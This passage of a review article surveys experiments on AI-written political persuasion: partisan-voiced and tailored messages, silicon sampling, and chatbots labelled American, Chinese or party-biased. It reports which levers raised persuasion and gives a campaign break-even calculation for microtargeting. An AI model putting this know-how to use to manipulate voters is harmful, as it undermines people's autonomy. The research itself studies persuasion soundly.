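The results varied by model and game, and the games tested how models share money, not how persuasively they write. Still, the role-play experiment used GPT-4, a chat model, with a few sentences of instructions. A campaign that gave a base model a detailed biography might produce a more recognizable partisan.

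### Headlines rewritten for conservatives

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used AI to change the voice of ten opinion headlines and their short summaries from the liberal news channel MSNBC. In their first study, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". The 176 conservative participants trusted the reworded headlines no more than the originals.

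In the second study, o3-mini rephrased the headlines to lower their emotional intensity and fit "a conservative communication style". For example, it changed a description of a policy as a license to discriminate to a statement that people viewed the policy as permitting discrimination. This time, conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. They also saw less bias in the headlines and were more open to considering the writer's perspective.

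Only part of that gain is likely to come from matching. Liberals also trusted the rewritten headlines more, by 0.16 points, which suggests that calmer headlines are more credible to everyone. The two groups' gains differ by 0.21 points, or 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rewriting also changed more than the voice. When other conservatives compared the old and new versions, they said in 38 percent of cases that a factual claim had changed. No version was calm but politically neutral, so the conservative style may have added nothing to the effect of the calm tone.

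Feroz and Kunst measured trust and openness but not whether readers changed their minds about the issues. Their result is compatible with the role-play experiment, since earlier experiments on messengers found much larger gains in trust than in agreement. The effect did not detectably vary with how strongly participants identified as conservatives or liberals, which counts against the prediction that strong identifiers respond more.

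Removing the other side's voice may also work better than adding the reader's own. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Headlines that leaned toward the other side scored 1.20 points below neutral ones, but those that leaned toward the reader's own side also scored 0.70 points below. The headlines made different claims, so the comparison is rough. But if a partisan tone makes a text less credible even to readers on the same side, a generic message could easily do as well as a matched one.

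### Why simulated readers are no substitute

Recruiting thousands of partisans is expensive, and researchers increasingly have LLMs answer as if they were survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) used it to run a source experiment with 791 personas based on different sets of values. The personas judged posts by Spanish party leaders. Each post was shown without an author and under the names of Pedro Sánchez on the left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the right and Santiago Abascal further right. Left-leaning personas penalized posts least under Sánchez's name and most under Abascal's, while right-leaning personas penalized them least under Feijóo's and most under Sánchez's. On posts about corruption, every name lowered support in every group.

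Social identity theory predicts this pattern, but the result comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, and people may behave differently. Feroz and Kunst show that testing only simulated readers can produce false support for the theory. They used six models to simulate their participants and gave the simulated readers the same headlines. All six models predicted that the milder wording in the first study would work, but it had no effect on real readers. In the second study, all six predicted larger gains in trust among strong identifiers, but the human participants showed no such difference.

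Models may have learned from their training text that partisanship explains how people react to the news, and then applied it too consistently. Soffer and colleagues found that LLMs were more likely to follow their own group's wrong majority when a member of the opposing group gave the correct answer. By contrast, people in Asch's experiments resisted a wrong majority far more easily when one other person gave the right answer.

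Matching is particularly hard to simulate because it is an interaction, meaning the message's effect depends on who reads it. Feroz and Kunst cite a study by Cui, Li and Zhou that repeated 156 psychology experiments with LLMs in place of people. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, and the effects they produced were generally too large.

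Newer models do better on some tests. In the human data that Hoq and Weninger analyzed, the gap between headlines from the reader's own side and the other side was 0.50 points. GPT-5.2 produced a gap of 0.43, or 86 percent of the human gap. The much smaller Gemma 2 produced 36 percent of it, and Llama 3.2 produced no gap. Without the human results, a researcher could not have known which model was most accurate.

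Simulated groups can also have realistic averages without containing realistic people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of 100 answers. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other:

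coverage gap = distance from real to simulated respondents ÷ distance from real to other real respondents

A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents represent the population as well as another sample of real people would. On an American election survey, six LLMs scored between 1.28 and 1.37. Drawing each answer at random from the real answers to that question scored 1.25. This method had the advantage of using the real data, but it ignored any connection between a respondent's answers. Larger models and more reasoning sometimes matched this crude method, but no LLM matched a statistical model that accounted for how answers are related.

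A study of GPT-5.4, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), likewise concludes that researchers should use simulated samples "only with great caution". Such samples can help find confusing questions or weak messages before an experiment, but they cannot show whether a matched message persuades people.

### Repeating the test with a newer model

No published experiment appears to have repeated the role-play test on human readers with a 2026 model. The closest later studies used different designs. Feroz and Kunst rewrote headlines, and *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had GPT-4.1 state which party's viewpoint it was speaking from.

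A useful replication would start with the manipulation check, revising the instructions or trying a base model with a long biography until most readers in a pilot study recognized the intended party. Researchers could also use the same arguments in the Democratic and Republican versions, so that only the voice differed, and measure readers' trust and how strongly they identified with their party.

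Suppose 85 percent of readers recognized the matched voice as their party's, while 40 percent guessed that the generic text came from that party. If being seen as ingroup adds 10 points to a message's effect, the matching advantage would be 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 points. An experiment could detect that with about 480 readers per condition instead of 27,000, and a result near zero would then be strong evidence against the theory.

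## AI messages fitted to the reader's ideology, values and background

In the role-play experiment, GPT-4 wrote as a supporter of a party. A campaign can instead describe the reader to the model without specifying how to use that information. If the reader is a 58-year-old Baptist nurse who votes Republican, the model might appeal to her party's values, borrow her church's language, use an example from a hospital ward, or do none of these. This is AI microtargeting, and researchers disagree about whether it works. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the results as mixed.

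### Climate speeches for liberals and conservatives

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for an advantage from matching in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked ChatGPT to write short political ads for climate action, each aimed at people who care about a particular moral value. The loyalty ad urged readers to stand up for the people and places they love, while the fairness ad described the harm climate change does to poor communities. Psychologists associate fairness and care with liberals, and loyalty, authority and purity with conservatives.

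In one study, 196 people read all five speeches. They rated how compelling each one was and said how much of $100 they would donate to the politician giving it. For each person, the researchers subtracted the average for the three conservative speeches from the average for the two liberal ones. This difference was larger the more liberal the person was, with a standardized effect (β) of 0.18 for the ratings and 0.24 for the donations. For donations, this means that each one-standard-deviation increase in liberalism went with a difference 0.24 standard deviations larger, or about $2.

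People who see five speeches in a row can compare them, which may exaggerate their preferences, so in a preregistered follow-up, 320 people each read only one speech, about either fairness or loyalty. Matching the speech to the reader's ideology still improved the ratings (β = 0.23), but its effect on donations shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.48).

Neither study included a generic climate speech or a control group, and neither measured views on climate policy before and after. They show that liberals and conservatives find different arguments convincing, so the gap they measure is between matched and mismatched messages. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of such a gap comes from matching and how much from mismatching.

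### A debate opponent with personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured 900 people's opinions before and after debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to choose arguments more likely to convince the participant.

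Researchers measured the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent. Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, the odds were 81.2 percent higher with a GPT-4 that had the data and 21.9 percent higher with one that didn't. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the data than without it. The 81.2 percent increase means that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not ties (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

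That figure compares GPT-4 with the data to a human without it. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which the original article reported as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected an error in that calculation in an *Author Correction*. The correct result is 48.7 percent higher odds (p = 0.07), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it in about 60 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, but the true share could be anywhere from 49 to 69 percent, so the experiment is compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

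Even if the benefit is real, it probably didn't come from sounding like a fellow group member. GPT-4 used much the same language with and without the data, relying on logic and facts, while the human debaters appealed more to similarity.

### Ten attributes and four issues

The largest test of single tailored messages found no benefit. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words for each person while they were taking the survey. Some readers got a message based on between one and nine true facts about them, and others got one based on false facts. A third group got a generic message, and a control group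 read nothing. These were the persuasive effects in points:

| Position the message argued for | Mismatched | Matched | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| On sanctions against China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| On support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| On renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

Matching had no detectable benefit over generic messages in this experiment, with a difference of 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37 points (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8, so an advantage of more than a point is unlikely for messages of this kind. Mismatched messages, which were tailored to wrong facts about the reader, did 3.08 points worse than generic ones, a significant difference (p = 0.016).

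Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero, and no attribute worked better than the others.

Readers may barely have noticed the tailoring. When Hackenburg and Margetts asked who would find the message most persuasive, readers of matched messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Telling GPT-4 to write as a partisan had an equally small effect on which party readers thought the writer supported.

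Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teaching political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move most participants away from their initial views. It used a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case, or a "motivational interview" in which it drew out the participant's own doubts. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, except for the motivational interview on immigration, which had no significant effect. Tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones on either issue.

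About 310 people read each kind of message in each experiment, far fewer than the 2,450 that the earlier calculation required to detect a 2-point difference. Argyle and colleagues could still detect a difference that size because, like Chu and colleagues, they measured opinions beforehand. They concede that they could have missed a difference of 1 to 1.5 points. Their result therefore rules out a large advantage from matching, but not one of about 1 point, the middle of the 0-to-2-point range that earlier experiments with human-written messages suggested.

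They also checked what the tailoring had changed by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when the same method was applied to one-sentence summaries of the main arguments. GPT-4 had mostly presented the same arguments in a different way. Appealing to the reader's values, as the climate speeches did, would have required different arguments.

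### Personalization compared with other ways to persuade

If tailoring adds less than a point, only a very large experiment can detect it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They tested three ways of personalizing the conversation. The simplest gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. The other two methods involved training models on this kind of information and nine demographic and political facts, including party and ideology.

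On average, personalization made a conversation 0.43 points more persuasive, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods added more than a point. Without personalization, a conversation moved people by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5 percent. Other changes made a larger difference:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |
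| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a message from it | 2.94 |
| Open-source models choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

An experiment that measured opinions only once would need about 53,000 people per condition to detect a gain of 0.43 points, under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculations. The smaller studies could easily have missed a benefit of this size, so their null results don't contradict it.

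Factual claims seem to have made the models persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalization added about as much as one and a half extra claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, fact-checks rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

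Models given another instruction, to use moral reframing (the method behind the climate speeches), were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. This is the most direct evidence that appealing to values can be a poor choice for an AI, although models without personal data had to infer the person's values from the conversation.

The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and current ones may be better at using information about a reader. They may also be better at finding facts, which would make it harder for a tailored message to outperform a generic one.

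### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. People can rate a speech as compelling without changing their minds, and the students Cohen studied could not tell what had influenced them. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings than on the money people said they would spend or give.

Research on counterspeech, which means replies that challenge abusive posts, shows how much a message's judged persuasiveness can differ from its effect on behavior. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested replies that versions of the Llama 2 model wrote to abusive comments from political forums on Reddit. Nearly 4,800 people judged how likely the replies were to persuade the comment's author. Two of the six tailored versions did as well as generic replies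 or better, and the other four did worse. Both of the successful versions used the ordinary model and gave it the preceding messages, and one also gave it the author's earlier comments. But Cima and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues that tracked what users posted afterward and found that tailored replies could increase abuse, while generic warnings reduced hateful posts.

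The measured effect of tailoring also depends on what matched messages are compared with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that the generic message moved readers by 8.37 points, matched messages by 5.62 and mismatched ones by 0.96. A study that compared only matched and mismatched messages would have reported that tailoring made GPT-4 almost six times as persuasive.

Experiments in which the AI always personalizes have a similar problem. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every persuasive chatbot knew the participant's political preferences. In an analysis of the conversations, personalization ranked as the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, they found no significant difference.

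The studies also differ in topic. Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages with generic ones, but only for consumer products. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive personality trait. The tailored ads for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people were willing to spend by $117 over a generic ad, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The tailored ads for sneakers had no significant advantage. An ad for Rome can offer nightlife to extraverts and ancient history to curious people, whereas a policy on sanctions is the same for every reader.

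Personality may also work differently from group membership in politics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that political ads matched to people's personalities were more effective than other ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report that *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Social identity theory predicts that the advantage of matching disappears when readers decide that the writer's membership is fake, but these studies don't test that prediction, because an ad matched to introverts isn't presented as coming from an introvert.

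Studies disagree about how much personalization helps, and the use of dialogue explains less of this disagreement than one might expect. A conversation gives a model more chances to use information about the reader, and Salvi and colleagues found their promising result in debates. But the study of 76,977 people also used conversations, and personalization added little. This may be partly because people reveal their concerns as they talk, so even a model without personal data can respond to them.

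### Group membership and the other traits

These experiments gave the models very different information, and group membership was rarely the main part of it:

| Study | Political or religious groups | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, climate speeches | None named | One moral value |
| Salvi and colleagues | Political affiliation | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment |
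| Hackenburg and Margetts | Party, ideology, religion | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, political engagement |
| Argyle and colleagues | Party, ideology, religion | Age, gender, race, marital status, income, occupation, education, location |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Party and ideology, in two of three methods | Initial opinion and reasons, demographic facts |

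A tailored message could therefore succeed because it matched the reader's age, or fail even though it matched her party. Hackenburg and Margetts came closest to separating these effects, since some of their messages used a single attribute. But only about 1,100 people read such a message, and GPT-4 had ten attributes to draw on. Roughly 110 people therefore read a message based only on their party, and roughly 110 read one based only on their religion, spread over four issues. Across all matched messages, each attribute appears about half the time, but usually alongside several others.

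A long list of traits could also weaken the appeal to any one of them. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile in a trial run, it tended to write one sentence for each trait. A ten-sentence message written that way from nine facts would have only one sentence about the reader's party. However, Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign that messages based on one fact were more persuasive than those based on nine, which suggests that this is not the main problem.

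In a published letter, Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had not personalized the experiment's messages enough, and that simple demographic facts are a worse basis for tailoring than personality or moral values. As Yazan and colleagues summarize the argument, a message fitted to a trait shouldn't work on someone who gives that trait little weight. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point but called the second "puzzling". Decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes, and these are the facts campaigns actually have.

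Social identity theory gives some support both for and against the idea that tailoring messages to a group makes them more persuasive. A lapsed Catholic who ticks "Catholic" on a form has little reason to respond to a Catholic appeal. But many people identify strongly with a party, so tailoring to party should work on them if it works on anyone. Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailoring did not differ by party, religion or political engagement. Engagement is only a rough measure of identification, though, because a person can follow politics closely without feeling attached to a party.

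A better test would have four conditions, in which the model gets only the reader's party, only nonpolitical facts about the reader, both, or neither. Comparing the party-only condition with the one that gives neither would show how much knowing the party helps the model persuade.

### Open references to the reader's background

Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide its tailoring, and so did Argyle and colleagues. Yazan and colleagues tested open tailoring instead. They had 407 people in Britain read about an invented city's plan for flood barriers and an expert recommendation to set money aside for its risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It made the same arguments to everyone, but in some conditions it announced that it would explain its point based on the person's work, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field.

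The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding references to the person's background reduced its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, and adding praise and emojis reduced it by about as much. An assistant that used both did roughly as well as the plain one, perhaps because people expect personal remarks from a friendly assistant and find them odd from a neutral one. None of these additions changed how many people rejected the experts' budget. In every condition, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved it changed their minds.

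The references to people's backgrounds also did not raise trust, which is the route to persuasion that social identity theory proposes. In the experiments of Platow and colleagues, people preferred an ingroup member only when each knew the other's group. This assistant showed that it knew a person was a nurse or a gardener, but it never presented itself as one. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of knowing a person's group, not of belonging to it.

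Training a model to talk like a group also has risks. Cima and colleagues further trained some versions of Llama 2 on comments from the political forums so that their replies would fit in. Raters found replies from the versions they tested more human but less persuasive. The training also raised the odds of an abusive reply almost fivefold, because many of the forum comments were abusive.

### Sources from both sides

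A tailored message might also cite the news outlets that the reader prefers. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, built a bot that predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument and drew on articles from ten outlets on the left, right and center. A total of 1,265 people, in groups of 10 to 28, judged whether political statements were true, saw other people's answers, and could then revise their own. Some saw answers from three other participants, while the rest saw answers from two participants and the bot, which always argued for the correct answer.

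People who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for people who didn't. The difference is equivalent to about 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The study didn't include a generic bot for comparison, so accurate information alone might have worked as well.

The shifts were larger when the bot's answers mixed cues from sources with different political leanings. If people trusted only their own side's outlets, answers that relied on those outlets should have worked best. Readers may have reasoned that a claim is more likely to be true if rival outlets agree on it. But the researchers did not assign the mix at random, so the mixed answers may have dealt with statements on which people were easier to convince.

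### When tailoring is worth the risk

The best remaining argument for tailoring is its low cost. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, Teeny says that AI allows "the industrialization of influence", because it can write a message for one person as cheaply as a message for everyone. If tailoring costs almost nothing, even a gain of 0.43 points may be worth having in a close election.

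But the campaign's data have to be right. The earlier formula for the break-even point applies here, with a gain of 0.43 points when the facts are correct and a loss of 3.08 points, from Hackenburg and Margetts, when they are wrong:

3.08 ÷ (0.43 + 3.08) = 0.88

A campaign would need correct data on about 88 percent of its readers to do better than with a generic message. Hersh estimates that 75 percent of the people on campaigns' Latino lists identify as Latino. At that accuracy, a campaign would lose about 0.4 points per reader compared with a generic message. The calculation is rough because it combines British conversations with American messages. It also overstates the danger for most lists, because the mismatched messages used only false facts about the reader, while some of the facts in a real database are usually correct.

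## Chatbots presented as coming from the reader's side or the other side

Most of the experiments on AI text left readers to guess which side the writer was on, and many guessed wrong. Researchers can avoid this by telling people which group a chatbot comes from. The model and its instructions stay the same, so only people's beliefs about the chatbot differ. The method works only if people can see a machine as a member of a group.

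### Computers as teammates

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested this with 56 students and a survival puzzle. Each student ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight, a mirror and a quart of water, by how much they would help someone stranded in a desert. A computer then presented its own ranking and a comment on each item, and the student ranked the items again. The researchers derived the computer's ranking from the student's by a fixed rule, so the two rankings differed by the same amount for every student.

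The researchers told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer". They told the others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of the team assignment, half of the students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, while the rest expected the researchers to judge only their own work.

The team label had no detectable effect on how much students felt like the computer's teammates or how far they moved toward its ranking. Sharing an evaluation with the computer had a large effect. Students who did so felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and conformed more to its ranking, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

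Tajfel's schoolboys favored their own group based on a label alone, so the result seems to count against social identity theory. Nass and colleagues suggest that a label may work only when it makes people feel that their fates are linked. That would fit the experiments on trust in strangers, where a shared label mattered only if both people knew about it. Nass and colleagues also argue that the small sample doesn't explain the result, because the label's estimated effects were so close to zero. This is too confident, because with 28 students on each side of the comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

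Labels did matter in later studies of robots. In *Minimal group* (2011), Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues presented the humanoid robot NAO to 45 people as a member of either their own group or another one. People rated the ingroup robot more favorably and saw it as more human. *Social categorization of social robots* (2012) found the same with nationality. In that experiment, 78 German students saw identical pictures of a robot named either Armin, a German name, or Arman, a Turkish one (Jarrett, *Robot prejudice*, 2012).

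In *Would you like to play with me?*, Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014) had 38 Germans play a card game with two robots at once, MAIK, which wore a German flag, and MALIK, which wore an Egyptian one. One robot was the participant's partner and the other a competitor. Participants evaluated MAIK more positively in both roles. They cooperated with whichever robot was their partner, but more when it was MAIK. Still, when they rated each robot as a team partner from 1 to 7, its role in the game mattered more than its flag, just as a common goal mattered more than a common label in the desert puzzle. MALIK scored 3.20 as a partner, while MAIK scored only 1.40 as a competitor.

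These studies mostly measured liking and cooperation, which may not lead to persuasion. An ingroup cue can also fail. *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, 2025) reviews work by Cumbal and colleagues in which Swedes rated a robot with a Swedish accent as less competent than robots with other accents. In a study by Edwards and colleagues, students in their twenties thought an AI instructor's voice belonged to an older adult. The older students still tended to find it credible, but the younger ones were less convinced.

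Seaborn also takes as an axiom that no machine belongs to the broadest ingroup, human beings. People might therefore think of a chatbot as American and still see it as an outsider, or treat it as a tool whose nationality doesn't matter.

### The same chatbot with an American or a Chinese label

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this with 403 Americans in *The persuasive power of large language models*. Participants read about a new model called either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. They then debated the model for three rounds on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. Both models were in fact GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's initial view.

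Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the chatbot's. The average rose from 25.41 to 35.78, a shift of 0.59 standard deviations. Because everyone debated a chatbot, some of the shift could come from people with strong initial views moving back toward the middle. But this would affect both labels equally, so it would not bias the comparison between them.

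The label had no detectable effect on how much people changed their views. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than the minimum set in advance as meaningful, ruled out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations in either direction. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. Inattention might explain the result of the role-play experiment, but it cannot explain this one, because the analysis included only people who remembered the model's name and country.

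Participants didn't treat the Chinese model with more hostility either. They made concessions to the two models about equally often, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin. Collective narcissism, which is distinct from identification, is a defensive belief that one's nation deserves more recognition than it gets. It predicted less attitude change equally for both models, although one might expect people with this belief to resist a rival nation's chatbot most.

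The label did affect one kind of trust. Before the debate, participants rated the model's competence, which Liu and colleagues call functionality trust, and its honesty and concern for users, which they call human-like trust. Competence ratings were the same for both labels, but human-like trust was 0.26 standard deviations higher for the model labeled American. This supports the prediction that people trust an ingroup source more than an outgroup one. Because there was no unlabeled model for comparison, it is unclear whether the American label raised trust or the Chinese label lowered it.

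### Why more trust did not mean more persuasion

The mediation formula shows how little persuasion a difference in trust of this size could produce. Suppose each additional standard deviation of human-like trust adds 0.25 standard deviations of attitude change. The effect through trust is then

0.26 × 0.25 = 0.065 standard deviations

or about 1 point on the 0 to 100 scale. The smallest effect that the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting was 0.28, or about 5 points. Detecting 0.065 would take about 3,700 people per label, and the study had about 200.

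The assumed 0.25 is higher than the evidence supports. In three of the four combinations of label and topic, human-like trust did not predict how far people's views moved. In the fourth, where a chatbot labelled Chinese argued about surveillance, people with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a foreign chatbot as sincere may also see it as sincerely loyal to its country. They found this pattern only after their planned analysis had failed, so it still needs to be tested in another study.

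Trust may also have changed during the debate. Participants gave their first ratings after reading a paragraph about the model, before it had made any arguments. When they rated its objectivity after the debate, their ratings no longer differed significantly between the two labels.

The experiment is therefore consistent with the idea that group membership influences people partly through trust. But it suggests that a chatbot's national label changes trust too little to matter much in a debate where the chatbot can answer every objection.

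### Warnings that ChatGPT favors the other party

A party label might matter more than a national one, since many Americans think about the rival party far more often than about China. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply and quality of affordable housing, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, tried over three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view.

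Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The first was blank. The second contained a general caution that AI systems can be biased, without mentioning a party. The third, called the light warning, described ChatGPT's training data as skewed against the participant's own party. The fourth, the heavy warning, added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

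The researchers measured agreement with the false claim from 0 to 4:

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Heavy warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the heavy warning is 16 to 40 percent. Complete changes of mind were also rarer after the heavy warning. Among people who had strongly agreed with the false claim, 22.1 percent gave it up entirely, compared with 34.4 percent after a blank screen.

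Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general caution did, so people were reacting to the direction of the alleged bias and not just to a reminder that AI makes mistakes. This is good evidence of an outgroup penalty. But no group was told that ChatGPT favored its own party, so the experiment provides no evidence of an ingroup bonus. It doesn't show, for example, that a chatbot presented as Republican would persuade Republicans better than an ordinary one.

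The warnings assigned ChatGPT to a group, but they also gave people reasons to doubt it. Someone with no attachment to either party might still discount a source with skewed training data. Adding a screen that describes a bias unrelated to parties, such as one in favor of technology companies, would help separate the two explanations.

In the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, arguments kept their full effect on partisans who knew that their leader disagreed. Those participants learned the opinion of a third person, and the argument itself was not attributed to a party. The penalty may be larger here because the party cue was about the source of the argument, which is where Turner's account predicts that group membership matters.

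### Arguing back

If people used the warning as a shortcut, they would be expected to ignore ChatGPT's arguments and put little effort into replying. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked this by having another LLM compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. After the heavy warning, people wrote more and argued more, but they were not detectably more dismissive.

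This resembles the experiment on the incompetent psychologist, where group membership made students think harder. It also suggests that a campaign's opponents could weaken a persuasive chatbot by getting people to argue with it, even if people keep using it.

The evidence on identification is less favorable to the theory. The penalty was not significantly larger among the strongest partisans or among those most hostile to the other party. One of the three hostility items in the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), was "My identity as a [Democrat/Republican] is connected to my core moral beliefs", which comes close to measuring identification. Strong identifiers could still have reacted somewhat more, because detecting a difference between subgroups takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

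The heavy warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots, but by less than it lowered persuasion (0.10 versus 0.22 standard deviations). The experiments on Francis Collins and solar geoengineering found the opposite pattern. The difference may arise because DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about trust in AI chatbots in general. A participant could decide that ChatGPT was biased against her party and still trust other chatbots.

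### Why the two experiments need not conflict

One experiment found no effect of an outgroup label and the other found a clear one, but the first was too small to rule out an effect of the size the second found. The heavy warning reduced persuasion by 0.34 points on the 0 to 4 scale, which works out to about 0.24 standard deviations, close to the published estimate of 0.22. Both estimates are below 0.28, the smallest effect that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. They would have missed an effect of 0.24 about one time in three.

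Standard deviations are not quite comparable between the studies because the scales differ. Liu and colleagues used a scale that ran from complete disagreement to complete agreement. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured only agreement with the false claim and gave a 0 to anyone who switched to the economists' view, however firmly they held it. Their scale therefore covers about half the range of opinion, so converting their effect of 0.34 out of 4 to 8.5 out of 100 would exaggerate it.

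Comparing the share of persuasion that people resisted partly avoids this problem. If the Chinese label had also reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 percent, the shift of about 10.4 points would have shrunk by 2.9 points, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues had only slightly more than a one in three chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

The true effects may also differ because, as Liu and colleagues suggest, Americans may feel less hostile toward a distant rival than toward the other party. The debate topics may have mattered too. Whether social media makes people stupid does not set Americans against Chinese people, so the national label had little to do with the debate and may not have made nationality salient. A debate about Taiwan or tariffs would be a harder test, since the chatbot's country would have something to gain if the chatbot won. Participants also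 read that the Chinese model was state-of-the-art, whereas the party warnings were explicitly about bias.

Neither study had the chatbot speak as a member of a group. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* did, using Democratic and Republican chatbots, but mainly to study how people feel about the parties.

### Fact-checks from partisan chatbots

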